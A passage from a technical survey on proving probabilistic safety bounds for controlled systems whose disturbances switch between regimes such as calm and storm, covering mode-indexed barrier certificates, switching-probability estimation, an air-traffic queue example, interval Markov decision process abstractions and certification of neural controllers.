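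**Switching that depends on the state.** A robot's chance of meeting ice depends on where it drives, whereas the weather changes in the same way whatever the robot does. If the switching probability is p_ij(x), the formula for the pair still works with p_ij(x) in place of p_ij. But the regime alone is no longer a Markov chain, and its long-run share depends on the controller. Switching frequencies recorded with one controller may then be wrong for another that takes a different route. *Ergodicity and stability of hybrid systems with piecewise constant type state-dependent switching* (2022) simplifies such models by approximating p_ij(x) with a piecewise constant function.

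**Gradual drift.** Here a continuous parameter θ, such as wind strength, replaces the regime. A simple model is

θ(t+1) = m + φ(θ(t) − m) + ν(t),

where the ν(t) are independent draws from one law with mean zero. If φ is between 0 and 1, the parameter tends to return to m. If φ = 1, it is a random walk, whose spread keeps growing: steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 add up to a standard deviation of 1 after 10,000 steps. The pair (x, θ) is again a Markov process with a fixed law. But θ adds a dimension to the space that the verifier has to cover with boxes, whereas a second regime only doubles the number of boxes.

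### Stochastic hybrid systems

These models are a type of stochastic hybrid system, which combines a continuous state with a discrete mode. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) classifies such systems by where randomness enters.

| Model | Time | Motion within a mode | Mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching diffusion | Continuous | Random at every moment | Random |
| Piecewise-deterministic Markov process | Continuous | Not random | Random time, or forced at a boundary; the state after the jump may be random |
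| Discrete-time stochastic hybrid system | Steps | Random | Random, with a random reset of the state |

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Adaptive Stabilizability of Continuous-Time Markov Jump Linear* (2026) studies a switching diffusion of the form

dx = (A_r x + B_r u) dt + D dW,

where u is the control input and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of independent noise. The matrices A and B depend on the regime r, but the noise strength D does not. A model of calm and storm would have to let D switch as well.

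A drone that flies predictably until a motor fails at a random moment follows a piecewise-deterministic process. *A coordination model for ultra-large scale systems of systems* (2013) explains that replacing the deterministic motion in such a process with diffusions gives the most general class of stochastic hybrid process.

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) sets out the discrete-time model. At each step, the controller chooses a command from the current mode and state. The model draws the next mode from a distribution that may depend on the mode, the state and the command. The next state comes from the current mode's distribution if the mode stays the same, and from a separate reset distribution if it changes. Multiplying the distribution for the mode by the distribution for the state gives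 a single transition distribution for the pair. Setting the probability of staying in a mode to zero in part of the state space forces a switch there, so the model can represent switches caused by terrain as well as random changes in weather.

*SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) includes models whose parameters are random but constant throughout each simulated run. Such models suit a drone with an uncertain payload better than one that flies into a storm mid-flight.

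### Air traffic in bad weather

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2011) modelled a stream of aircraft entering a region where storms reduce capacity. Samari and colleagues later used the model to test a certificate. Time runs in steps of 20 minutes. Let n(t) be the number of aircraft in the queue at the boundary, N(t) the number that arrive, e(t) the number that cross and d(t) the number delayed. The equations are

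e(t) = α n(t−1) + β,
n(t) = n(t−1) + N(t) − e(t),
d(t) = n(t−1) − e(t).

Arrivals follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4.9 per step, and only α and β depend on the weather regime. Substituting the first equation into the second gives n(t) = (1 − α) n(t−1) − β + N(t), so if the weather never changed, the mean queue would settle at (4.9 − β)/α.

| Weather | α | β | Mean queue | Mean delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
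| Favourable | 0.98 | 0.09 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| Adverse | 0.04 | 4.22 | 17 | 12.1 |

In adverse weather, the gap between the mean queue and 17 closes by only 4% per step. Three hours of such weather raise the mean queue from 4.9 to about 8.6, so the delay depends heavily on how long the storm lasts.

Zhou (2014), in *Uncertainty Evaluation in Large-Scale Dynamical Systems*, models the duration of a storm with a chain of three bad-weather states and one good state. A storm starts in the first bad state and usually passes through the other two, remaining in each with a probability of about 0.7 per step. Once the weather is good, it stays good. The storm lasts about 9.4 steps on average, or just over three hours, and its most likely length is seven steps. With a single bad state and the same mean, the most likely length would be one step. The extra states give realistic storm lengths within an ordinary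 Markov chain. When Zhou replaced the random duration with its mean, the predicted backlog changed considerably.

Zhou's linear rule for e(t) approximates a queue in which at most 10 aircraft can cross per step in good weather and 5 in bad. Under the linear rule, 4.22 aircraft cross in bad weather even when the queue is empty, which makes the number of delayed aircraft negative. A safety proof for the linear model therefore may not hold for the queue.

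Zhou also tracks the queue without this approximation by treating weather and queue length as one Markov chain. Each transition probability is the probability of the weather change multiplied by the probability of the queue change under the current weather. With the queue capped at 100 aircraft, the chain has 404 states, one for each combination of the four weather states and a queue length from 0 to 100. The linear model uses only eight numbers to track the mean backlog.

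Samari and colleagues simplify the model further before computing their certificate. They replace the random arrivals with their mean and set every entry of P to 1/2. Each kind of weather then lasts 40 minutes on average, and the weather at each step does not depend on the weather before it. Their matrices also swap the two values of β given in their list of parameters. With β = 0.09 in adverse weather, the mean queue there would settle at about 120 aircraft instead of 17.

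### Estimating the switching probabilities

If the regimes are visible in past data, p_ij is usually estimated as the number of switches from i to j divided by the number of steps spent in i. In the calm and storm example, a record of 10,000 steps contains about 2,000 storm steps but only about 80 storms. Each storm ends only once, so the accuracy of the estimated probability of leaving a storm depends on the number of storms. Its standard error is about 11% of its value, roughly one over the square root of 80. For a regime seen five times, the error would be about 45%.

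If severe storms also last 25 steps on average but take up only 0.2% of the time, a record of the same length would contain 0.8 of them on average, and nearly half of such records would contain none. Recording 80 severe storms would take about a million steps, or 38 years at 20 minutes per step.

Small errors in p_ii matter most when regimes persist. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.96, the modelled mean stay is 25 steps instead of 50.

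*Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018) proves that, for some chains, estimating every row of P within a given error requires a number of observations proportional to the number of regimes divided by the long-run share of the rarest one. Learning the physics of each regime is harder still. The method in *Identification and Adaptive Control of Markov Jump Systems* (2021) needs an amount of data that grows with the inverse square of the rarest regime's share, so if that regime becomes ten times rarer, the method needs a hundred times as much data. The paper argues that any method would need at least ten times as much.

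Forecasts can supplement scarce records. Zhou fitted the four-state chain to storm durations simulated by a larger weather model. *Using Stochastic, Dynamic Weather-Impact Models in Strategic Traffic* describes matching such simulations to probabilistic forecasts. The accuracy of the resulting P is limited by the accuracy of the forecasts and the larger model.

Estimating a switching probability as zero is especially risky, because a regime the model can never enter has no effect on the certificate. If 10,000 calm steps contain no switch to a severe storm, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only switching probabilities above about 0.0003 per step. At that rate, a mission of 100 steps that starts in calm air could still have a 3% chance of meeting a severe storm.

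## How is safety proved when the regimes and their switching probabilities are known?

When an engineer knows the transition matrix P and the disturbance law of every regime, the pair of state and regime (x, r) follows one fixed law, so the proof of the bound b + cT applies to the pair. The certificate has to depend on the regime as well as the state. A drone three metres from a wall is in more danger in a storm than in calm air, but a function of position alone gives both situations the same value.

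In what follows, the present regime r(t) determines the physics and the disturbance law for the step from t to t+1. The system then draws the next regime r(t+1) from row r(t) of P.

### The exact recursion

Let S_k(x, i) be the probability that the system stays safe for k more steps from state x in regime i. It is 0 if x is unsafe. If x is safe, then S_0(x, i) = 1 and

S_{k+1}(x, i) = Σ_j p_ij E[S_k(f(x, π(x), w, i), j)], where w has law μ_i.

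Regime i supplies the gust and moves the state, and the sum then averages over the regimes j that may come next.

The formula is exact, but S_k soon becomes too complicated to store. If switching is the only source of randomness, each sequence of regimes has its own set of starting states from which the system stays safe, and S_k(x, i) is the total probability of the sequences that are safe from x. With two regimes and a given first one, there are 2⁹⁹ sequences of 100 steps, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Samari and colleagues note that the number of regions on which S_k is constant grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the motion in each regime is linear apart from a constant shift and the safe set has flat sides.

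If there are also random gusts, S_k is an integral with no known formula, but a grid can approximate it. The work grows only in proportion to the number of steps or regimes, but the dimension of the state is again the obstacle because the number of grid points grows exponentially with it. At 100 points per coordinate, a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs 10¹² points in each regime.

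### One certificate for each regime

A mode-indexed certificate replaces the recursion with inequalities. It is a family of functions, one V_i for each regime i, with four properties:

1. V_i(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. V_i(x) ≤ b_i for every initial state x.
3. V_i(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
4. E[Σ_j p_ij V_j(f(x, π(x), w, i))] ≤ V_i(x) + c for every safe state x, where w has law μ_i.

It follows that a system starting in regime i fails within T steps with probability at most b_i + cT. The proof is the same as the earlier one, except that Z(t) now equals V_{r(t)}(x(t)) until the system fails. The fourth property bounds the expected increase in Z whatever the current regime, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound on the failure probability.

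In principle, these conditions can give the exact failure probability, even over unlimited time. Let F_i(x) be the exact probability of ever failing from state x in regime i. It equals 1 at unsafe states, and at safe states it equals its expected value at the next step, so the functions F_i form a mode-indexed certificate with c = 0 and an exact bound. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions in a similar way, by relaxing the Bellman equations, which are the recursion's counterpart for an unlimited horizon. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) treats continuous functions, which matter for neural certificates because the usual networks are continuous. In practice, a computer searches a class of polynomials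 or networks that may not contain F_i.

### Adding an offset for the storm

Suppose an engineer has a single function V and has verified it separately in each regime, with allowance c_i in regime i. The simplest mode-indexed certificate adds a constant for each regime:

V_i(x) = V(x) + h_i.

The offset h_i is a surcharge for the trouble that regime i is likely to bring later. The expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x) + c_i, so the fourth property holds if

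c_i + Σ_j p_ij h_j − h_i ≤ c for every regime i.

The state, the network and the gusts no longer appear. What remains is a small system of linear inequalities.

Take the calm and storm allowances from before, 0.0005 and 0.01, with b = 0.02 and T = 100. Calm turns to storm with probability 0.01 per step. Let storms now end with probability 0.05 per step, so that they last 20 steps on average and fill a sixth of the time. Set the calm offset to 0 and call the storm offset d. The two inequalities are

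- in calm air: 0.0005 + 0.01 d ≤ c;
- in a storm: 0.01 − 0.05 d ≤ c.

Increasing d raises the left side in calm air, because a storm may begin, and lowers it in a storm, because the storm may end. c is smallest when the two left sides are equal, which gives d = 0.0095/0.06 ≈ 0.158 and c ≈ 0.0021. This c is the long-run average of the two allowances, (5/6) × 0.0005 + (1/6) × 0.01, and no choice of constant offsets gives a smaller one.

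A mission that starts in calm air therefore fails within 100 steps with probability at most 0.02 + 0.208, or about 0.23. If it starts in a storm, the offset adds 0.158 and the bound is about 0.39. Without P, the engineer would have to assume the storm allowance at every step, and the bound would be 1.02.

The result depends on P. If storms end with probability 0.04 instead of 0.05, the bounds rise to 0.26 and 0.45. To update them, the engineer only has to solve the two equations again, without rechecking V.

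### Sharper bounds from the same allowances

Constant offsets waste something at the end of the mission. A vehicle that finishes in a storm still carries the surcharge of 0.158 for bad weather it will never meet. The remedy is to let the offset depend on the number of steps left. Let h_i(0) = 0 and

h_i(k) = c_i + Σ_j p_ij h_j(k−1).

With one step left, the offsets equal the allowances, 0.0005 in calm air and 0.01 in a storm. With two steps left, they are 0.0011 and 0.0195. V plus the current offset never rises on average, so the failure probability is at most b + h_i(T), where h_i(T) is the sum of the expected allowances over the mission. A mission that starts in calm air has about 13.9 storm steps on average, and one that starts in a storm has about 30.5. Each storm step adds 0.0095 more than a calm step, so the bounds are 0.07 + 0.0095 × 13.9, or about 0.20, and 0.07 + 0.0095 × 30.5, or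 about 0.36. The reduction of about 0.026 is the surcharge of 0.158 times the one-in-six chance of finishing in a storm.

The time-varying certificates of Mazouz and colleagues generalise this idea by letting the whole function change from step to step, not only the offset. Their proof is by induction on the number of steps left. It also works for a jump system if the certificate has a regime index and the expectation includes the sum over p_ij.

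Another gain is possible if V shrinks in proportion to its size. Lavaei and Frazzoli (2022), in *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Interconnected Stochastic Systems with Markovian Switching*, replace the right-hand side of the fourth property by κV_i(x) + ψ, with κ below 1. If κ + ψ ≤ 1 and unsafe states have a value of at least 1, the failure probability is at most

1 − (1 − b_i)(1 − ψ)^T.

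The lane vehicle meets this condition because its steering cuts V = x² to a quarter of its value before the gusts add their variance. With κ = 0.997, an offset of 0.167 and ψ = 0.0022, the bound is 0.21 for a mission that starts in calm and 0.35 for one that starts in a storm. Unlike b + cT, this bound never reaches 1, and for a mission that is stormy throughout it gives 0.64, where b + cT gave 1.02.

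| Method, for 100 steps | Start in calm | Start in storm |
|---|---|---|
| Storm allowance at every step | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Constant offsets | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Offsets that depend on the steps left | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Constant offsets with proportional decrease (lane vehicle) | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The timing convention changes these figures slightly. Lavaei and Frazzoli let the old regime drive the step, as here. Samari and colleagues do the same in their recursion, but their certificate condition evaluates V_j at the state that regime j produces, so the new regime drives the step. The index i then refers to the weather of the previous step, which is slightly less informative about the next one, and the storm offset falls from 0.158 to 0.149. The difference is the extra allowance for a single storm step. Either convention is sound, but an engineer who computes a certificate under one and reads the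 starting regime under the other leaves a step out of the bound.

Offsets also help to prove that the system reaches its target. Suppose that a reach-avoid certificate V falls by 0.02 per step on average in calm air but may rise by 0.05 in a storm. V alone proves nothing about a mission that may meet storms. With the same P and a storm offset of about 1.17, V_i falls by 1/120 per step on average in both regimes. For a success probability of 0.99 in calm air, V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in unsafe states. The bound on failure is then 1% for a mission that starts in calm air and 2.2% for one that starts in a storm. The expected time until the system reaches the target or the danger level of 100 is at most 120 steps from a calm start and 260 from a storm start.

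### Certificates that multiply

Samari and colleagues proposed a different condition for jump systems in which switching is the only source of randomness. They call the result a multiplicative barrier certificate. It is a family of nonnegative functions G_i, low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, such that for some γ below 1

Π_j G_j(f(x, j))^{p_ij} ≤ γ G_i(x),

where f(x, j) is the next state if regime j drives the step. The left side is a weighted geometric mean of the possible next values. Where the values are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

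Σ_j p_ij log G_j(f(x, j)) ≤ log G_i(x) + log γ.

Since log γ is negative, the logarithm of the certificate must fall on average. This is easier to satisfy than requiring the certificate itself to fall on average, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. For example, if a quantity either doubles or shrinks to 0.49 of its size at each step, with equal probability, its arithmetic mean grows by a factor of 1.245 per step, but its typical growth factor is the square root of 2 × 0.49, about 0.99. Almost every run therefore shrinks to zero, even though a few very large values make the average over many runs grow.

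The condition comes from stability theory. In *Almost sure Stability of Stochastic Switched Systems*, Della Rossa and Jungers (2022) proved that, for linear systems whose regimes can all be reached from one another, the state tends to zero with probability 1 exactly when there are functions that satisfy a product condition with γ below 1. But the state may move far from zero before it converges, and safety depends on how far it moves.

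**The example without an additive certificate.** Samari and colleagues motivate the product form with the two-regime system from the previous section, in which each regime multiplies one coordinate by a number a > 2 and sets the other to zero. Both regimes are equally likely at every step. Suppose V_1 is a homogeneous polynomial of degree h, so that multiplying the state by a multiplies V_1 by a^h. At a point on the first axis, regime 1 multiplies V_1 by a^h and regime 2 sends the state to zero. The expected next value is therefore a^h/2 times the present one. This factor is greater than 1, so an additive certificate with c = 0 is impossible. The product condition holds there because one of its factors is zero.

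For a = 2.01, a computer searched for certificates of the form G = αx₁ + βx₂ by alternating between candidates and counterexamples, as in the learner-verifier method. In about five seconds it found x₁ + 4.45x₂ for one regime and 4.45x₁ + x₂ for the other. These functions give a 68% probability that a system starting within distance 1 of the origin never enters the unsafe set, where both coordinates lie between 95 and 100.

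The argument rules out only homogeneous polynomials. The function x₁^θ + x₂^θ, with θ ≈ 0.993 chosen so that a^θ = 2, is an additive certificate with c = 0, because each coordinate's term doubles or vanishes with equal probability and so keeps the same mean. It proves a safety probability of at least 99.2%. The true probability is 100%, because after one step at least one coordinate is zero and the state can never enter the unsafe square.

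Fractional powers work here because G^θ is approximately 1 + θ log G for small θ, so if log G falls on average, G^θ should too. Similarly, Ogura and Martin (2014), in *On the Mean Stability of a Class of Switched Linear Systems*, recall that for linear systems, roughly speaking, stability of the mean of the pth power becomes equivalent to stability with probability 1 as p tends to zero.

**Does the infinite-horizon bound follow?** The main theorem of Samari and colleagues needs one more condition, because log G tends to minus infinity where G tends to zero. It asks for an inner set, contained in the initial set, that surrounds all the zeros of G and from which every regime leads back into the initial set. Let G be at most a on the initial set and above A on the unsafe set, and let m be its lowest value outside the inner set. The theorem then puts the probability of ever failing at no more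 than

log(a/m) / log(A/m).

The earlier quantity, which either doubles or shrinks to 0.49 of its size, is a counterexample. Let the initial set be all x from 0 to 1, the inner set all x from 0 to ½, and the unsafe set all x above 1,000. Take G(x) = x in both regimes. The product condition holds with γ = 0.99, and doubling from the inner set gives at most 1, so every condition holds. With a = 1, A = 1,000 and m = ½, the theorem limits the failure probability to log 2/log 2,000, or about 9%.

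The true probability p of passing 1,000 from x = 1 is at least 73%. The expected next value of x^0.041 equals its present value, because 2^0.041 and 0.49^0.041 average 1. Every run either passes 1,000, landing at 2,000 at most, or shrinks to zero. The starting value of x^0.041, which is 1, can therefore be no more than p × 2,000^0.041, so p is at least 0.73.

The bound fails because Ville's inequality applies only to a quantity that is never negative, and log(G/m) is nonnegative only outside the inner set. A run that enters the inner set can leave it again, and each exit is a new chance of reaching the unsafe set. The theorem accounts for only one such chance. Samari and colleagues omit their proofs for lack of space, so the paper contains no argument that would resolve this problem. Using the small power x^0.041 makes the certificate valid. This function is additive with c = 0 and proves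 a failure probability of at most 75%, which is close to the true value.

Their second case study is the simplified air-traffic model from the previous section, whose state consists of the queue and the number of delayed aircraft. Multiplicative certificates gave a safety probability of 97% over unlimited time, compared with 63% for the best additive certificate of the same linear form.

We can learn little about air traffic from these percentages. The unsafe set is a small square in which the queue and the number of delayed aircraft both lie between 4.95 and 5. With arrivals fixed at 4.9 per step, the queue in the model exceeds the number of delayed aircraft by exactly 4.9 after every step, so the system cannot enter the square in any weather. The computer also checked the conditions only where both numbers lie between 1 and 5. Two such numbers differ by at most 4, so the system leaves the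 checked region at its first step. The 97% figure also relies on the faulty theorem. The comparison still suggests that, within a fixed linear form, a product condition can separate the initial set from the unsafe set more widely than an additive one.

### Replacing the system with a finite model

One can also approximate the system with a finite model and run the recursion on that model, instead of searching for a certificate. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Rickard, Badings and colleagues, 2022) does this with an interval Markov decision process. A Markov decision process has finitely many states, and in each state a controller chooses an action that determines the probabilities of the next state. In the interval version, each probability is known only to lie between two limits, so a guarantee must hold for the worst-case probabilities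 within those limits.

Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells. Each action aims for a target point, such as the centre of a cell. The action is available in a cell only if the motors can steer every point of the cell exactly onto the target, leaving aside the noise.
2. Draw samples of the noise in each regime and count how many would carry the system from the target into each cell. A statistical bound turns the counts into an interval for each probability.
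3. Combine cells and regimes. The probability of moving to a given cell while the regime changes from i to j is the probability of the cell under regime i, multiplied by p_ij.
4. Let a program compute the actions that maximise the worst-case probability of success, and convert them back into motor commands.

Suppose low wind continues with probability 0.9, and sampling gives an interval of 0.2 to 0.3 for the probability of landing in a given cell. Then the probability of landing there with the wind still low is between 0.18 and 0.27, and the probability of landing there with the wind now high is between 0.02 and 0.03. If the intervals for each regime are all correct with 99% confidence, the intervals for two regimes are all correct with at least 98% confidence.

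In the main example, a drone has to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle, with probability at least 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in low wind and 1.5 in high wind. At each step, the wind switches from low to high with probability 0.1 and from high to low with probability 0.3. The finite model has 51,030 states, half for each regime. It has 92.7 million transitions with 100 noise samples and 154 million with 200. Computing the available actions took 8.5 minutes, computing the intervals took 70 minutes, and finding the best policy took 40 seconds.

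Half of 51,030 cells spread over six dimensions is only five or six cells per dimension, so the model is coarse even at this size. More noise samples narrow the intervals, which may raise the guaranteed probability. A satisfactory controller may exist even if the method doesn't find one.

Rickard and colleagues also studied two rooms warmed by a radiator and a stronger fan heater, with one regime for each placement of the heaters. The guaranteed probability of reaching a comfortable temperature depended on the starting regime, most clearly when both rooms were cold. They warn that assuming the wrong starting regime leads to wrong conclusions. The guarantees were better when the controller could order the heaters to swap rooms than when the heaters swapped at random, even though the orders sometimes failed.

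For stochastic hybrid systems, *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) also uses the intervals to cover the error from treating all points in a cell alike.

### Large networks and continuous time

If 200 rooms each have two regimes, the building has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of regimes, too many to compute a certificate for each. Lavaei and Frazzoli instead compute a certificate for each subsystem separately. The condition for each subsystem includes an extra term that limits how much its neighbours can raise the value of its certificate. If these terms together satisfy a single matrix inequality, a weighted sum of the subsystem certificates is a certificate for the whole network. They used this method to design temperature controllers for a network of 200 rooms. Their search uses polynomials and requires polynomial dynamics, so it does not apply directly to a neural controller.

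Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2019) give a similar condition for continuous-time systems in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, with switching rates λ_ij in place of the probabilities p_ij. In regime i, the expected rate of change of V_i along the motion, plus Σ_j λ_ij V_j, must be at most c. The rates may depend on the state, as when a robot may drive onto ice. The failure probability over a time T is again at most b + cT. Anand and colleagues also treat a common certificate, which uses one function for all regimes and needs no switching rates, but they note that such a function often does not exist or gives a loose bound.

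These bounds can help verify more complicated requirements, such as never visiting two regions in a forbidden order. An automaton, a finite diagram of the ways to break the requirement, splits the task into a sequence of simpler problems, each about reaching one region from another. For each problem, a certificate bounds the probability of reaching the second region from the first.

### What a neural controller adds

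The mode-indexed condition does not require a simple controller, because the network π enters only through the next state f(x, π(x), w, i), as it did with one regime. For every box of states, the verifier now has to prove the expected-decrease condition once per regime. These proofs are coupled through the switching probabilities P, because the condition for regime i contains the certificates of all the regimes that may follow it.

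One can fold the coupling into a single function for each regime, V̄_i(x) = Σ_j p_ij V_j(x). The condition then reads

E[V̄_i(next state)] ≤ V_i(x) + c,

which has the same form as before except that different functions stand on the two sides. If the regimes share the same physics and differ only in their disturbance laws, much of the work can also be shared. The verifier bounds each V_j at the next state once for each cell of disturbances, and then weights these bounds differently for each regime.

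For example, suppose the gusts are divided into three cells: strong from the left, weak, and strong from the right. Suppose also that, in that order, V_calm at the next state is at most 5, 2 and 5, and V_storm is at most 6, 3 and 6. With the switching probabilities used above, the bounds on V̄_calm are 5.01, 2.01 and 5.01. If the cells have probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 in calm air, the expectation there is at most 2.31. The bounds on V̄_storm are 5.95, 2.95 and 5.95, and with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the expectation in a storm is at most 4.45. The box passes only if, throughout it, V_calm exceeds 2.31 and V_storm exceeds 4.45 by the required margin, less any allowance. The cells must cover the strongest gusts of the storm.

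Training stays mostly the same, except that the loss gets a decrease term for each regime. With only a handful of regimes, the sum over j can be computed exactly, so only the disturbances need sampling. The certificate can be one network with an output for each regime. The controller can also take the regime as an input if a device detects it in real time, as Lavaei and Frazzoli assume.

The offset method needs even less, because an engineer can use an existing single-regime verifier to check one neural certificate V under each disturbance law separately and record the allowances. The linear inequalities for the offsets then couple the regimes. The drawback is that V must have the same shape in every regime, although the best certificate for a storm may give far more weight to speed or to the distance from a wall.

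A finite model is less convenient for a network that is already trained. The method of Rickard and colleagues computes its own commands so that every point of a cell goes to the same target. A fixed network sends different points of the cell to different places, so the verifier has to bound the whole range, which widens the intervals.

No published work appears to certify a neural controller directly under Markov switching. The logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues assume a single disturbance law. In continuous time, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) verifies neural controllers, including one for an inverted pendulum with random disturbances, and Kong and colleagues train the controller and certificate together. Neither method includes regimes. The certificates built for jump systems do include them, but these certificates are polynomials, and the finite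 models assume linear motion within each regime.

The missing step seems to require engineering and computation more than theory. In continuous time, a certificate must have second derivatives, and Kong and colleagues note that this rules out the common piecewise-linear networks. The switching term Σ_j λ_ij V_j contains only the certificates' values, so it requires no additional smoothness.

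## What can be proved when the switching or drift is only bounded?

The bounds in the previous section depend on the transition matrix P, and past records may be too short to determine its entries. Often an engineer knows only which regimes can occur, a range for each switching probability, or how far the true disturbance law can lie from the nominal one. A proof then has to cover every law and every order of switching within those limits.

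### Any order of switching

Suppose the engineer knows the disturbance law of each regime but nothing about when regimes change. A common certificate is a single function V that satisfies the expected-decrease condition under every regime's law, with one allowance c. It also covers every mixture of those laws, because an expectation is linear in the law. If a step is calm with probability a and stormy otherwise, then

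E[V(next state)] = a · E_calm[V(next state)] + (1 − a) · E_storm[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) + c.

The weight a may change at every step and may depend on the state or the whole past, so the bound b + cT holds for every switching order, even one an opponent picks while watching the vehicle.

However, c must be the worst regime's allowance. With the allowances used so far, the bound for 100 steps is again 1.02, which guarantees nothing. Adding an offset for the storm doesn't help, because that method relies on storms ending. For the lane vehicle, the product form of the bound still gives 0.64.

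A common certificate has to hold for every order of regimes, including a storm at every step, so even the best one can't prove more safety than the vehicle has in an endless storm. It may prove less, since some systems are safe in each regime alone but unsafe when they switch between regimes.

Mixtures of calm and storm also do not cover wind that strengthens gradually from one to the other. If gusts follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 metres in calm air and 0.4 in a storm, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25 is not a mixture of the two. Suppose a drone hits a gatepost if a gust pushes it between 0.2 and 0.3 metres to either side. The probability is about 4% in calm air and 16% in the storm, but 19% at the intermediate strength. This problem does not arise for V = x², because its expectation depends only on the gusts' mean and variance. For a neural certificate, the verifier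 has to check the whole range of wind strengths.

### Switching probabilities within limits

Limits on the switching probabilities recover much of what the common certificate loses. Suppose that calm turns to storm with a probability p between 0.005 and 0.02 per step, and that storms end with probability 0.05. With a storm offset d, the two inequalities from the previous section become

- in calm air: 0.0005 + p d ≤ c for every p from 0.005 to 0.02;
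- in a storm: 0.01 − 0.05 d ≤ c.

The left side for calm air is largest at p = 0.02. Setting the two left sides equal at that value gives d = 0.0095/0.07 ≈ 0.136 and c ≈ 0.0032. A mission that starts in calm air therefore fails within 100 steps with probability at most 0.02 + 0.32, or about 0.34. If it starts in a storm, the bound is about 0.48.

These bounds hold even if p changes from step to step. At each step, the proof uses the inequality only for the current value of p, and the engineer has checked it for every value p can take. So p may depend on the time of day, or rise as the robot drives toward the ice.

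| What the engineer knows about switching | Bound from a calm start |
|---|---|
| Storms begin with probability 0.01 and end with probability 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Storms begin with probability 0.005 to 0.02 and end with probability 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Storms begin with any probability and end with probability 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Nothing | 1.02 |

Knowing that storms end helps little if the next one may begin at once. Limiting how often storms begin does not lower c unless storms also end with some minimum probability, because otherwise the storm inequality again requires c ≥ 0.01.

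With more regimes, each row of P can lie anywhere in a polytope, and the worst case is at one of its corners. For constant offsets, the engineer can find this corner directly by giving the regime with the largest offset as much probability as the limits allow, then the next largest, and so on. For a general mode-indexed certificate, the worst corner can differ from state to state, so the verifier has to test every corner for each box of states.

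### When the order of the transition matrices matters

In the calm and storm example, the bound is the same whether p varies or is constant but unknown, because the worst case is p = 0.02 at every step. In general, allowing variation can weaken the bound.

Suppose a system has three regimes, and the squared error quadruples at each step in regime 1 and halves at each step in regimes 2 and 3. Transition matrix A sends regime 1 to regime 2 and keeps regimes 2 and 3 where they are. Matrix B sends regime 1 to regime 3 and regime 2 to regime 1, and keeps regime 3 where it is. Under either matrix alone, the system spends at most one step in regime 1, and the error converges to zero. But if A and B alternate, starting with A, a system that starts in regime 1 returns to it every two steps, and the squared error doubles each time.

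There is an exact test for this danger when the dynamics are linear. In *Stability and disturbance attenuation for a switched Markov jump linear system*, Lutz and Stilwell (2014) assume that the transition matrix at each step comes from a finite list, in an order not known in advance. One of their motivating examples is a controller on a wireless link, where jamming or moving radios change the probability of losing a message.

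Their certificate uses a separate quadratic function of the state for each combination of regime and possible sequence of the next M transition matrices. The controller doesn't need to know the sequence, which is used only to split the proof into cases. At each step, the sequence drops its first matrix and adds a new one at the end, and the certificate must decrease on average whichever matrix is added.

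Lutz and Stilwell prove that the expected squared state shrinks exponentially, at one common rate for all orders, exactly when such certificates exist for some finite M. An engineer can therefore try M = 0, then M = 1, and so on. This search ends if and only if the system is stable, so it never ends for the example with A and B.

The number of cases can become very large. With two regimes and two matrices, there are up to 2 × 2^M quadratic functions. If the only known guarantee is that the expected squared state stays below 10 × 0.9^k times its initial value after k steps, the formula in the paper gives M = 20, or about two million functions. According to the paper, this estimate is conservative, so a smaller M may suffice.

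The result concerns stability and the damping of disturbances, but without noise the same functions never rise on average, so Ville's inequality also gives a bound on the failure probability. Suppose that, for states equally far from the origin, their values never differ by more than a factor of 5. A system that starts within 10 centimetres of the origin then has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a metre away. The approach doesn't carry over directly to neural controllers, because the exactness of the test depends on linear dynamics.

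### Parameters that are unknown but fixed

An engineer who knows only the range of an operating condition, such as wind strength or wheel grip, can represent it with a parameter u instead of listing regimes. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add u to the state x and look for a certificate V(x, u) that meets the usual requirements for every permitted u. Their construction keeps u constant during a run, so the operating conditions may be unknown but cannot change.

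One of their examples shows how much the proof depends on this. A walker starts at a position s between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90. At each step it moves by a + u + r, where the command a is at most 0.6, u is an unknown constant between 0.25 and 0.5, and r is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25. Their program chose a = 0.6 throughout and found the certificate

V(s, u) = 0.5u − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ s.

The walker advances by at least 0.6 per step on average, so V falls by at least 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is enough for a proof if u is constant. If u rises from 0.25 to 0.5 during the run, V jumps by 0.125 and the expected-decrease condition fails, even though a larger u helps the walker. The walker is in no real danger, because it moves forward by at least 0.1 at every step whatever u does. The function 1 − s/200, which does not contain u, falls by at least 0.003 per step for every u in the range. It is a common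 certificate, so it also covers a varying u.

The distinction also affects the controller. In one version of the problem, Mallik and Žikelić allow a different strategy for each u, so a controller must know u to follow the right one. In the other version, the conditions must hold for every possible action, which covers any neural network but is hard to satisfy.

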